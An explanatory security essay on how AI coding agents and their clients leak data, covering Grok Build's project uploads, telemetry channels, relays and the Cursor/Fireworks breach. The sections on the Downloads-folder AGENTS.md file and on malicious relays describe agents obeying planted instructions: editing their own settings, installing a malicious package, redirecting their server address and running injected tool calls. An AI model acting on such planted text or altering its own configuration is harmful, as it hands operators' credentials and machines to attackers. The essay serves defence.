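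This is an honest description of the software, and it agrees with what Pirch and colleagues found. But members of a group chat may not realise how much it requires of them. If five friends who all trust each other share an agent, and one of them forwards a funny message from a stranger, the agent reads text that their trust in each other doesn't cover.

The operator's private conversations are also exposed. By default, an agent whose tools run outside a sandbox can list, read and search the sessions of every agent on the gateway. A friend could ask the shared agent what the operator discussed with it last week, and no technical limit would stop the agent from answering. In a sandboxed session, an agent can see only that session and the sessions started from it, so an operator who allows group chats should at least use `non-main` mode. A separate gateway with no access to the operator's files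 is safer, and the project recommends separate agents or gateways for teams on Slack.

The project's defaults limit who can start a conversation. Most channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code, and groups must be on an allowlist. These measures keep strangers from giving the agent orders directly but do not protect members from each other.

On a shared computer, OpenClaw's recommended file permissions keep other ordinary accounts, but not an administrator, out of `~/.openclaw`. Other accounts can still reach a gateway that listens only on the local machine, so authentication still matters. The project advises using a dedicated account for the gateway in this case.

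The same advice makes sense on the example laptop, which has only one human user. The project says to treat anyone who can modify `~/.openclaw` as a trusted operator. If the gateway's files belong to the operator's everyday account, the host assistant and any malicious package the operator installs can modify them, so both count as trusted operators. The operator would not knowingly give either one control of their WhatsApp account.

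### The same agent in a container or a microVM

Suppose the operator takes the whole gateway out of its container and runs it in a microVM with the same mounts, keys and network rules. Some of the data paths change:

| Data path | In a container | In a microVM |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the kernel | May expose the host | Exposes the guest; reaching the host takes a further flaw |
| Docker daemon | The host's, if the operator mounts its socket | Can be a separate daemon inside the VM |
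| Mounted folders | Readable, and writable if the operator allows it | The same |
| Keys stored beside the agent | Readable by its commands | The same |
| Permitted network destinations | Reachable | The same |
| Tool output | Goes to the model provider | The same |

The daemon may be the bigger gain for OpenClaw because it lets the gateway create containers for its tools without getting control of the host's Docker, so the operator can have both layers and avoid the choice described earlier.

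On Linux, the separate kernel closes an important path from the container to the host. It adds less protection on a Mac, where a kernel bug would first expose Docker's own Linux VM, its other containers and the folders shared with it. A microVM for each agent would mainly separate the agents from one another there.

A careless mount is unsafe even with a microVM, as the July 2026 report on Cowork showed. Anthropic also warns that an agent can alter code in a writable project folder under any kind of isolation.

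Other protections often come with a sandbox product but do not depend on the type of sandbox. Docker's guide reports that its sandbox limits OpenClaw to the workspace folder, filters network destinations, and uses a proxy outside the sandbox to add model keys to requests. An operator could build the same proxy for an ordinary container. The guide describes adding keys only for model providers, so a WhatsApp login that the gateway keeps in its own files would still be inside the sandbox with the agent.

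A microVM is worth the trouble on a Linux laptop whose agent reads strangers' messages and runs code. The operator should first remove the `.env` file from the mounted project, which takes a minute and helps with any kind of sandbox.

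## Grok's coding agent: uploads outside the conversation

In July 2026 a researcher found that Grok Build, a command-line coding assistant from xAI (now part of SpaceX and also calling itself SpaceXAI), was uploading a project's Git history and all the current files Git tracked, whatever task the operator gave it. The history, which Git keeps in the project folder, records earlier versions of files, so it can still contain a `.env` file that the operator has deleted.

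### What the researcher measured

cereblab (2026), in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, describes tests of version 0.2.93 on a Mac with an ordinary consumer login. The researcher sent the client's traffic through a proxy and told the Mac to trust the proxy's certificate, which made the encrypted requests readable. Each test file contained a unique marker, so a marker in the traffic identified the file it came from.

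The model requests contained whatever the agent had read, as expected. When the agent read a `.env` file with dummy passwords, the requests included the passwords unredacted. The client also put them in an archive of the session and uploaded the archive to storage.

Other uploads contained the project itself. In the clearest test, cereblab told the agent to reply "OK" and not to read or open any files. The client still uploaded a Git bundle, a single file from which Git can rebuild a project. cereblab rebuilt the project from the captured request and recovered four saved versions and 47 files, including a marked file the agent had never opened. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.

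In a test on 12 GB of random files, the model requests came to 192 KB, while the storage uploads had reached 5.10 GiB when cereblab stopped recording. The uploads continued even after xAI's server began refusing model requests because the free quota had run out.

The captures prove that xAI's servers accepted the data, and file lists prepared by the client name a Google Cloud storage area for it. The captures do not show that xAI trained models on the data or that anyone there read it. cereblab did not test files that Git is set to ignore. According to The Hacker News (2026), the bundle left out an ignored file if the operator had never committed it (saved it as part of a version).

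Git bundles work that way, but not every upload may have. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes a user who ran the program in their home folder and reported seeing it upload SSH keys and a password manager's database. A commenter on cereblab's report, using the same build, found 339 queued uploads in Grok's local log. One session's project folder was an entire home folder.

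It is unclear how many other versions behaved this way, how many users were affected, or how long xAI stored the data, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026).

### Why the history matters

Suppose the operator commits a project on Monday with an API key in `.env`. On Tuesday they notice the mistake, delete the file and commit again. The key is no longer in the current files, but Git keeps Monday's version in the hidden `.git` folder. If the client later uploads the Git history, anyone with that upload can restore Monday's version and read the key.

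Telling Git to ignore `.env` on Tuesday would not have helped, because that affects only later commits. The operator could remove the file from the history, but only in copies they control. The reliable remedy is to replace the key. The Hacker News recommends that people who used Grok Build replace every credential that the agent read or that was in a tracked file or anywhere in the history.

Ordinary agent work can also leak Git history. If an agent searches old changes for the source of a bug, any key in the output goes to the model provider. A container that mounts the project folder usually includes the `.git` folder too. An operator can reduce this exposure by giving the agent a shallow clone, which contains only the latest version. If the original is on the same disk, Git makes a full copy unless the operator writes the source as a `file://` address.

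### What the model controls and what the client controls

The model decides which tools to call. The client runs those tools, but it also runs other code without any request from the model. cereblab's instruction not to read files reached the model, which apparently obeyed it. The upload did not depend on the model's output, so no wording of the instruction could have prevented it.

For the same reason, permission prompts, auto mode and a sandbox for shell commands would all have missed the uploads. A domain-based egress allowlist would probably have failed too, because the captured uploads went to the same host name as the model requests, under a different path. Path-based rules could have separated them. Running the whole client in a container would have limited the uploads to the mounted folders, but a mounted project would still have been uploaded with its full history.

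The client has its own entry in the list of actors, even if the model provider publishes it, because publishing the client gives a company more access than providing the model. On the example laptop, company A as model provider can read only what the client sends, but as the client's publisher it could use an update to collect anything the operator's account can open. xAI could change Grok Build's behaviour without an update, because the client took some of its settings from xAI's servers.

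### Privacy settings that did not stop the upload

Grok had a setting called "Improve the model", which controlled training but not uploads. With it turned off, the client still uploaded the whole project, and xAI's server still returned a setting that enabled uploads.

In response to the report, xAI pointed users to the `/privacy` command and said that it never retained code or trace data for customers with a zero data retention arrangement. Both concern what xAI keeps, and cereblab tested `/privacy` and found that it did not block what the client sent. Hackaday warned that the setting applied only to the current session.

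The commenter who found the queued uploads reported that a local configuration setting, `disable_codebase_upload`, stopped whole-project uploads even when other settings forced them on. Stopping the session archive uploads required separate telemetry settings.

xAI later said it had respected users' choices to disable data upload. That may be true of the local settings, but someone who had turned off "Improve the model" could reasonably have expected more. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* also reports that xAI had advertised "nothing from your codebase transmitted to xAI servers during a session". No assistant with a remote model could keep that promise while reading the operator's code.

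### What xAI changed and whether it deleted the data

cereblab published the findings on 12 July. On 13 July the same 0.2.93 program made no storage uploads in six retests, and xAI's server now returned settings that disabled them. Elon Musk, who runs the company, promised that day that all previously uploaded user data would be "completely and utterly deleted".

On 15 July xAI released the program's source code and acknowledged that data retention had been on by default during the early beta. It said it had turned this default off on 12 July. It has not explained why the client collected whole projects, although Musk said that retained data helps with debugging. In *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, Gergely objects that Git history and `.env` files don't help with debugging. This is mostly convincing, because years of old versions would rarely help an engineer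 reproduce a fault, though the current files might.

Nobody appears to have independently confirmed the deletion. In its 15 July announcement, xAI referred to "all retained data deleted" but also said "we are deleting" the data, so it is unclear whether the deletion had finished. In a note added on 14 July, cereblab called the deletion unconfirmed. CyberInsider found that xAI had published no advisory and had not said whether it would notify affected users.

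According to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), xAI added a section on Grok Build to its security FAQ on 28 July. The FAQ, last updated on 10 October 2026, describes a consent screen and the privacy settings but does not mention the deletion, which, even if confirmed, would not make an exposed key safe again. It discusses only what xAI retains and does not list what the client sends.

### Claude Code's documented channels

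cereblab also compared other assistants, according to The Hacker News. Claude Code and Codex uploaded no repository bundle. Gemini uploaded none while idle, but its test on a realistic task hit a usage limit before finishing.

Claude Code does have several channels besides its model requests. In May 2026 Anthropic documented them as follows for operators who use its own API:

| Channel | Content | Default | Off switch |
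|---|---|---|---|
| Model requests | Prompts, tool output and the model's answers | On | None, since the agent needs them |
| Usage metrics | Speed, reliability and usage patterns, without code or file paths | On | `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` |
| Error reports | Operational errors, sent to the company Sentry | On | `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING` |
| `/feedback` | The full conversation, including code | Sent when the operator runs the command | `DISABLE_FEEDBACK_COMMAND=1` |
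| Transcript sharing | The conversation, subagents' transcripts and the raw session log | Sent only if the operator answers "Yes" after a rating request | `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEEDBACK_SURVEY=1` |
| Hostname check | The name of the site that Claude is about to fetch | On | `skipWebFetchPreflight: true` |

Unlike Grok's uploads, the two channels that send whole conversations both require the operator to act. Before uploading a shared transcript, the client redacts known patterns for keys and tokens but leaves source code and file contents unredacted. `/feedback` can also open an issue in a public GitHub repository if the operator chooses.

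Anthropic states that usage metrics exclude code and file paths, but it does not say the same about error reports. An operator with sensitive projects might reasonably turn off error reporting first.

Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC` turns off all the optional channels except the hostname check. That check sends the site's hostname but not the page's full address or contents, though the name of an internal site may be confidential. Turning off the hostname check also removes Anthropic's blocklist of unsafe sites, so the operator needs permission rules for web fetches.

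Metrics, error reports and `/feedback` are normally off by default for operators who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, while rating requests and the hostname check stay on. But since version 2.1.126, metrics are on by default if the platform that hosts Claude Code manages the provider settings.

### Testing a client's claims

A decrypting proxy like cereblab's shows the destination, size and content of each request that passes through it. Some clients reject the proxy's certificate, and a helper process may bypass the proxy. cereblab first used a simpler tool that counted the bytes sent by one process. It showed less than 1 MB, so the researcher wrongly concluded that the large uploads had failed. The tool missed the uploads because a separate process handled them, and some data could go directly to Google's addresses. Measuring all traffic from outside the machine, for example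 at a router, avoids that mistake, but without decryption it reveals little more than destinations and volume.

Dummy secrets make the contents easier to recognise. A useful test folder would have a different marker in each of these:

- a file the agent will read;
- a file it has instructions not to read;
- a file that the operator committed and later deleted;
- a file that Git ignores.

A plain search for the markers can miss them in compressed data. In an early run, cereblab found no trace of an unread file in the readable traffic, but could not decompress the project upload that might have contained it. Only the later bundle showed whether unread files were uploaded. The dummy keys also lacked the format of real ones, so the test could not rule out that Grok redacted keys it recognised. Invalid keys in a realistic format would test for that.

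Reading the source can reveal uploads that happen only under conditions the tester did not create. But Grok Build has 844,530 lines of Rust by Willison's count, far more than one operator can review closely. Willison found remnants of the upload code, including a function that now only returns an error. The public repository began with a single commit, so reviewers could not see how the code had developed. SpaceXAI's *Grok Build* explains that the company periodically copies the source from an internal repository, so the program an operator downloads may differ from the published version. Building from source removes that doubt but does not show what the server does with the data it receives.

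Off switches also need testing. The commenter on cereblab's report first wrote that two of Grok's telemetry settings had no effect, then found that environment variables on the test machine had overridden them. The revised test fails if it cannot observe whether a setting worked, and it includes a script to run after every update.

Even then, a clean result applies only to the version and account tested, under that day's server settings. The same Grok program uploaded whole projects one week and none the next. An operator who cannot keep repeating the tests is better off running the client in a container or VM with a shallow clone and no credentials except the client's own login, so that an unexpected upload would expose little.

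## A changed server address: when the model provider is not who it seems

Grok Build uploaded far more than its users expected, but it sent the data to the company they had signed up with. A client can also send its ordinary model requests to the wrong company. Claude Code, Codex and similar programs read the server's address from a setting, so whoever changes that setting decides who acts as the model provider.

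### Why people change the address

Many organisations run a gateway, a server that forwards requests to a model provider, to manage keys and costs in one place. Stanford University's *claude best practices* gives users the address of the university's gateway. The US Department of Energy's *CLAUDE CODE* (2026) shows how to enter a government gateway in a settings file inside the project folder. It also covers Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for reselling access to Claude.

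Other people change the address to use a different company's models. DeepSeek's *Integrate with Codex* offers a script that points OpenAI's client at DeepSeek. The Codex command line, the ChatGPT desktop application and the VS Code extension share one configuration file, so a single change redirects all three.

There are also commercial relays (or "routers"), which sell access to many companies' models through one address. Customers choose them for lower prices, easier payment or models unavailable in their region, as Wu, Zhao and colleagues explain in *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026).

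### What the server at that address receives

Each request to the model provider carries a login and the conversation so far. In July 2026, the security company Backslash tested whether Claude Code would send the login to a different server. It planted a recognisable fake token on a machine and pointed Claude Code at Backslash's own server. *Your Claude Code Token Might End Somewhere You Don’t Expect* (Backslash Security, 2026) reports that the token arrived with the next ordinary command, and that nothing on the screen showed where the request had gone. All six versions that Backslash sampled behaved this way.

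Most people have a token from signing in through a browser. It lets whoever holds it use the models as the operator, read the account profile, upload files and start new Claude Code sessions, but not create API keys. Using an API key instead does not reliably protect the operator, because in Backslash's interactive tests the client sent the sign-in token whether or not a key was set.

The conversation may be more valuable to an attacker than the login, because it includes the operator's messages and recent tool output. Clients also resend the history, so resuming an old session at a new address can disclose a `.env` file that the agent read before the change.

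The false provider can also do harm through its replies. An agent's client runs the tool calls it receives and cannot distinguish a model's call from one the server made up. On the example laptop, whoever controls the host assistant's address can therefore request commands that run with the operator's permissions. The same attack on the containerised agent's client gives access to the container and its mounts.

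Encryption in transit does not prevent any of this. It keeps outsiders from reading the traffic between the client and the server. The certificate check confirms only that the server matches the address in the setting, so a stranger's server passes the check for its own address. Even an honest relay has to decrypt each request before forwarding it over a second encrypted connection.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

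An attacker can change the address without access to the laptop if the agent will make the change for them. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security reported that it had found an `AGENTS.md` file in a customer's Downloads folder, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). Developers use these text files to give instructions to coding agents. This one looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but it told Codex to install a malicious npm package. Forever's software blocked the installation.

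Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever's researchers assume that a browser saved it from a compromised website, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. Chrome, Edge and Firefox save files to the downloads folder without asking, and a web page can start a download without a click. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that Bleeping Computer checked a demonstration of this with a harmless file. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but a text file does not trigger that check.

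Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* gives the fullest account of the tests that followed. Codex ignores such files in untrusted folders, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex began by editing its own settings and then installed the package, regardless of the task the researchers gave it. Most runs used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated VM. Because Codex changed its machine-wide settings, every later session ran the attacker's command in any project the user opened.

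For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own file, which presented a new server address as a company's internal gateway. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses suspicious ones, but it made this change in about 50% of tests. Its requests then went to the researchers' server with the login token attached. Starting with the next session in that folder, the server could pose as the model and request commands outside the sandbox. The file was also written to make Claude Code start a helper agent, which would connect through the new address immediately. In roughly one in five tests, this let the researchers run code before the session ended.

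Help Net Security gives these rates without the number of attempts, so readers can't tell how precise they are. The rates also can't be used to rank the two products, because each was tested with a different file that had a different aim, although the researchers did find Claude much harder to fool.

Forever replayed a captured token against Anthropic's service and, in Help Net Security's words, "took over the account". Backslash, which read a token's permissions without replaying it, says the token does not allow account takeover because it cannot create API keys. The two findings are compatible, because a thief can act as the operator while the token works but cannot use it to create a separate key that would outlast it.

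About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, and Clubic reports that Claude Code had started there over 1,300 times. Forever monitors agents, so its customers are probably heavier users than most, but the habit is easy to understand. People download a spreadsheet or an archive and ask the assistant to work on it there.

Forever sees nothing for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. Help Net Security reports no reply or fix from either company. Forever's view is fair for instruction files in general, which are useless if agents ignore them, but less convincing for the redirect, because a client can refuse to take its server address from a project folder, as Codex already does.

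### How often relays misbehave

Someone who chooses to use a relay puts its owner in the same position that Forever's researchers obtained by deception. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid relays bought from online shops and 400 free ones collected from public communities. According to the blogger Crosley, in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the researchers registered an account with each relay, ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, executed the tool calls that came back and watched what happened.

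Nine relays (one paid, eight free) inserted malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen free relays used AWS credentials that the researchers had planted to detect unauthorized use. One relay emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose key had passed through it.

Nine of 428 is about 2%, but the true share could be higher. One relay began tampering only after 50 requests, and another attacked only sessions that ran commands without approval in projects written in Rust or Go. The planted credentials reveal theft only if someone uses them, so a relay that copied everything and waited would have gone undetected.

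An honest relay may also forward requests through a dishonest one, and normally only the first relay in the chain is visible to the client. Liu and colleagues set up decoy relays with weak access controls, and other people's requests were later routed through them. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that the decoys received traffic from 440 Codex sessions, including 99 credentials, and that 401 of those sessions ran commands without asking for approval.

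Wu and colleagues found much less tampering. They tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to coding and set-up questions. These relays had English websites and took credit cards or PayPal, and were probably more respectable on average than free services from public forums. The test requests were also single questions with no credentials or long history, so they would not have triggered a relay that tampers only when an agent is unattended. Neither study could detect a relay that stores conversations without altering them.

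Wu and colleagues did find smaller irregularities. Four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls even though the request had switched tools off. The calls named a harmless dummy tool, 24 of them came from one relay, and none appeared when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units in which providers measure and bill text) than the official service for identical requests. Those relays were either adding hidden instructions to the request or counting tokens differently. Hidden instructions would concern an operator more than a larger bill would, because an agent might act on them.

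A company that runs its own gateway has no incentive to cheat itself, but attackers can still compromise the gateway. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, the most widely used open-source relay software. According to Help Net Security, the added code could access every request and response that the affected systems handled.

### Why the agent's own safeguards do not help

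In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do with tampered replies. They recorded normal sessions of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode on three real programming tasks, replayed the model's answers through their own relay, and inserted one malicious tool call per run. They tested 400 different calls on each task, for a total of 1,200 runs per configuration.

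None of the agents blocked any calls in the built-in modes tested, including Claude Code's auto mode. The automatic reviewer's requests pass through the same relay, which can also tamper with the verdict. Anthropic's figure of 89% of dangerous commands blocked therefore applies only when the client is communicating with Anthropic. Claude Code's planning mode, which is supposed to be read-only, also failed because the restriction is an instruction to the model, and the relay had bypassed the model.

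The zero needs qualifying because Fu and colleagues left out the mode in which a person approves each action, and they counted only calls refused before they ran. A sandbox that let a command start but cut off its network access would presumably have scored zero too. Operators are still unlikely to notice the tampering from the agent's work, since the share of tasks completed fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

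Two added checks stopped only some of the malicious calls. An allowlist of network domains and package names stopped 31% to 44%. A separate reviewing model, reached directly at its official address, stopped 39% to 64%, depending on the model and on how well the relay had disguised the call. Between 9% and 53% of the calls the reviewing models blocked were harmless.

### Controlling who can change the address

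Protecting the address makes more sense. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* says that Codex ignores settings in a project folder that would redirect credentials or change the model provider, and prints a warning when it finds them. Claude Code accepts a new address from any project folder the operator has trusted. Since the fix described earlier, it waits for the trust prompt, but Backslash found that trust extends to every folder inside a trusted one and that the client does not show the prompt again when the settings change. An update to an already trusted project can therefore redirect the client. No prompt appears in scripted mode, which automated jobs use.

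Anthropic rated Backslash's report "Informative", reasoning that an attacker who can change an address set in the operator's shell already controls the account. Backslash accepts that but correctly says it does not apply to a file that arrives with a routine project update. A rule like OpenAI's would break the Department of Energy's per-project arrangement, but those users could move the address to the settings file in their home folder, which Stanford's guidance already uses. The rule would mainly inconvenience people who need different gateways for different projects.

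The rule would have stopped the Claude Code redirect, which relied on a project's settings, but not the change to Codex's machine-wide file. The agent must therefore also be unable to write to its own configuration. In Claude Code, this requires both the sandbox and a permission rule for the file tools. Companies can go further with centrally managed settings that local files cannot override, as Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) notes. Neither measure interferes with a gateway that the operator or an administrator set up beforehand.

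**Fixed destinations.** An egress allowlist around the whole client blocks requests to an unknown server, as with the earlier flaw that leaked API keys. A legitimate gateway needs one extra entry on the list. Backslash warns that the list does not help if the false address is on a host it already permits, such as a cloud platform where anyone can rent a server.

A token that expires quickly is useful to a thief for less time, but the client keeps sending new tokens to the thief's server while the redirect lasts. Limiting what a token can do helps more. Anthropic's servers blocked Claude Code's automation token from accessing account keys, so Backslash recommends using that token for automated jobs. An operator who only uses a company gateway can sign out of the ordinary login and keep just the gateway's key. In Backslash's test, no sign-in token reached the server once the credentials file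 was gone. These measures don't protect the conversation or stop the server from sending false replies.

**Approval for a new address.** Backslash proposes that the client name the destination and ask before it sends a login anywhere unusual. Gateway users would see an extra prompt, and unattended jobs would need approval in advance. People who see constant prompts refuse few dangerous commands, but this prompt would be rare enough to attract attention. It could still fail against the disguise that Forever used, because an employee may not know whether an unfamiliar address is the company's gateway.

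A relay could also prove what software it runs. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes AEGIS, a relay that decrypts requests only inside an enclave, a protected part of the processor whose code the client can verify before it sends anything. In the paper's tests, AEGIS blocked all four kinds of attack by a malicious relay. Gateways would stay usable, but their owners would have to adopt AEGIS and clients would have to require the verification. Fu and colleagues would prefer providers to vouch for their output, for example by digitally signing each reply. That would expose altered tool calls but would not stop a relay from reading requests.

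An operator who finds an unfamiliar address should correct it before signing in again, or the client will send the new token to the same server. The operator should then replace any secret that appeared in the redirected sessions. The server could also have sent commands for the agent to run, so the operator should assume the machine may have run a stranger's code.

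## Cursor and Fireworks AI: stored tool output and its later theft

Even when a client sends its requests to the right company, that company may store them and share them with subcontractors, and an attacker can steal the stored copies long after the session ends. This happened in October 2026 at Cursor, the SpaceX-owned company behind a code editor with a built-in AI agent. An attacker stole old session records, found working credentials in some of them, and eventually distributed malware to the editor's users.

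### From a shared key to a tampered extension

Fireworks AI runs AI models on its servers for other companies. Cursor used it to train and run models. Cursor shared data with Fireworks through a read-only storage bucket (an online folder that programs open with an access key) and gave Fireworks a key.

Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* sets out what followed, according to Cursor:

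1. The attacker obtained the key through Fireworks and copied data from the bucket. It held records of coding-agent sessions (traces), mostly from 2025.
2. Some traces contained unredacted credentials. With these the attacker got into online services that Cursor used internally, and so reached archived source code, support data, usage figures, summaries of some conversations, and credentials that customers had sent to support staff.
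3. On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to place altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace, where users of the editor download add-ons.
4. Cursor removed the copies, took the marketplace offline and had the attacker's server shut down. It detected the last malicious activity on 1 November.

The credentials in step 2 gave access to Cursor's own services, so at least some of them presumably came from sessions in which Cursor's staff used their own product.

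TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that the traces came from less than 0.05% of users and that the exposed credentials affected less than 0.01% of customers. In a service with a million users, 0.05% would be 500 people, and the attacker needed only a few useful credentials. Cursor says the breach did not affect customers' code repositories, its production systems, the editor and its official updates, or the data of people who had turned on Privacy Mode.

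Cursor's monitoring detected the intrusion. According to TecnoAndroid, Cursor revoked Fireworks' key and replaced the exposed credentials, but by then the attacker had a credential for publishing extensions.

Fireworks had two break-ins in October, and press reports do not make clear which one exposed Cursor's key. Greig (2026) describes both in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. A criminal group took billing information and secrets in the first incident, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October. On 23 October, attackers broke into a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and they used that access to reach the machines a day later. The first incident fits better because the thieves took secrets, but the second also exposed customer data, and five days might have been enough for the rest of the attack.

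Fireworks' early notices understated the damage. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Fireworks at first found no evidence that anyone had accessed models, training data or queries. After the later break-in, it told the note-taking software company Notion that only synthetic test data seemed to be involved. Four days later it warned of real customer records. A reassuring first notice is therefore weak evidence that a key is safe to keep.

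### What the extension did on users' machines

Cursor's marketplace offered the altered extension for about eleven hours, and up to 5,000 users received it. *В расширение Claude Code для Cursor внедрили троян для удалённого доступа* (2026), a Russian news report, lists the data it collected, including the computer's name, the user's account name, the working folders, the email address in the Git settings and the names of environment variables. The extension then tried to give the attacker lasting access through SSH, the standard service for remote logins. It added the attacker's key to the list of accepted keys, then tried to turn the service on and open a connection from the laptop to the attacker's server.

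The backdoor failed on most machines, according to Cursor. Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026) attributes the failure to a step that needed administrator rights. TecnoAndroid reports that the backdoor failed on many Windows and Mac computers where SSH was not already running. These explanations are compatible, since turning on SSH normally requires administrator rights. Developers who had already turned on SSH were probably in more danger.

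It is unclear how many backdoors worked. Updating the extension does not remove a backdoor, so people who installed version 2.1.312 or 2.1.313 from Cursor's marketplace around 29 October need to check their accepted SSH keys and look for programs that start automatically. They should also replace any credentials the extension could have read. Like any program running under the operator's account, the extension could have opened much more than it is known to have collected.

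These users may have had no connection with Fireworks. Someone could have chosen Anthropic's models, turned on Privacy Mode, and still received the malware through an ordinary update. Privacy Mode governs how Cursor handles conversations, so it presumably did not affect which extension the marketplace supplied. Anthropic's genuine extension was also intact. The list of actors for a client must therefore include its distributor as well as the company that writes it.

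### The route from a file to the attacker

A credential can get into a trace because a developer pastes it into a prompt or because the agent reads it from a file. Reports on the breach do not separate the two. If the operator of the example laptop had used Cursor's agent in 2025, and the agent had printed `.env`, the key in that file could have travelled as follows:

| Where the key is | How it gets there | What would break the chain here |
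|---|---|---|
| `.env` on the laptop | The operator saves it | Keeping the file out of the agent's reach |
| Tool output in the client | The agent prints the file | Redaction before the client sends the request |
| Cursor's servers | The client sends the output with its next request | Privacy Mode, or deletion soon after the answer |
| The bucket shared with Fireworks | Cursor copies the trace there | Redaction before sharing, or deletion after use |
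| The attacker's computer | The attacker opens the bucket with Fireworks' key | Nothing removes the copy, but revoking the key in it makes it useless |

Privacy Mode was the only control users had in the middle of this chain. The stolen traces came from sessions with it off, which Cursor could use for training. Turning it on would have kept a trace out of the bucket, but the key would still have reached Cursor.

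If the client had redacted the key before sending the request, neither Cursor nor Fireworks would have received it. Redacting it on Cursor's servers would have protected only the later copies. Either approach could have missed ordinary passwords, as OpenClaw's redaction can.

Deleting old traces would probably have worked better, since it does not depend on recognising a secret. A trace from 2025 was at least nine months old when the attacker copied it, so a 30-day limit would have removed most of the bucket's contents. Cursor had a reason to keep the traces, because training needs many examples, but the passwords in them were of no use for training.

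The bucket's read-only setting, like a read-only mount, did nothing to stop the attacker from reading everything.

### Subcontractors as actors

An operator who used Cursor could have learned about Fireworks well before the breach. In May 2025, Willison (2025) went through Cursor's public list of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle customer data for it. Cursor ran its own models on Fireworks, used Amazon, Microsoft and Google for servers, and forwarded requests to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI depending on the user's choice of model. Willison recommends reading such lists to find out how a product works.

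A list of names does not show the operator what data each company receives or how long it keeps that data, and it may not include the subcontractor's own suppliers. Fireworks' second break-in began at a cloud company that had no direct dealings with Notion's users, for whom it was a supplier's supplier.

According to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*, Notion used open models run by Fireworks to answer some questions. Fireworks also sorted users' questions into categories for Insights, a feature that shows companies how their employees use AI. The stolen transcripts came from Insights. An employee may well have considered which model would answer a question, but not that the question would also be used for usage statistics.

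Arghire (2026) reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* that the theft affected fewer than 1% of workspaces and that most transcripts could not be linked to a customer. They lacked users' names, workspace numbers and tool output, but contained everything users had typed. Removing names protects someone who pasted in an API key much less than someone who asked an embarrassing question, because anyone who finds the key can use it, and its format often shows which service issued it.

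Uber lost a different kind of data through Fireworks. It notified nearly 150,000 drivers that thieves had taken their names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers, according to the Russian business outlet Инк.

Some subcontractors hold less sensitive material. In November 2025 an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, which measured how people used OpenAI's website for developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Warns of Mixpanel Data Breach Impacting API Users* reports that the data included names, email addresses and rough locations, but no prompts, answers or API keys. A thief could use it to write a convincing fake email from OpenAI, but that is much less serious than having a working password. Operators reviewing a provider's list of subcontractors should start with the companies that run models or store conversations.

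### How long Anthropic keeps a conversation

Cursor's traces were available to steal because the company had kept them. For Claude Code, the period depends on the account, the model and the features used. These are the main periods that Anthropic and Anthropic's *API and data retention* give for copies on the company's servers:

| Account or data | Period |
|---|---|
| Consumer plan, training not allowed | 30 days |
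| Consumer plan, training allowed | 5 years |
| Team, Enterprise or API account, standard terms | 30 days |
| Commercial account with zero data retention | Not stored after the answer, with exceptions |
| Transcript shared after a rating request | Up to 6 months |
| Conversation sent with `/feedback` | 5 years |

Allowing training on a consumer account therefore also lets Anthropic keep a printed password about sixty times as long as it otherwise could.

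Operators with ordinary commercial Anthropic accounts should assume that conversation content is kept for 30 days unless their contract gives a different period. Anthropic gave 30 days as the standard period in May 2026, but its December documentation seems to contradict this by saying that it does not keep conversation content by default, except for certain models. That statement appears in a list of commitments about features that need storage, so it probably describes what those features keep and does not replace the account's standard terms. The December documentation also calls 30 days the "standard" setting, and customers still have to request zero data retention, which would make little sense if every commercial customer already had it.

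Some company accounts have a much longer retention period. Anthropic's Compliance API, which gives organisations access to records of how their members use Claude, can capture transcripts of Claude Code and Cowork sessions that ran on members' own machines. Anthropic stores these transcripts for six years unless the organisation has set its own period. An employee who has read only the 30-day figure could badly underestimate how long a key from their `.env` file will stay on a server.

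Using Claude through another company changes whose terms apply. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud, the cloud company processes the data under its own rules. An operator whose containerised agent uses OpenAI's or Google's models likewise has to check that company's terms for the exact account, because the model's name does not determine the retention period. The points to check are the same: how long the company keeps conversations, whether a training setting changes that, which features are exempt, and what happens to flagged sessions.

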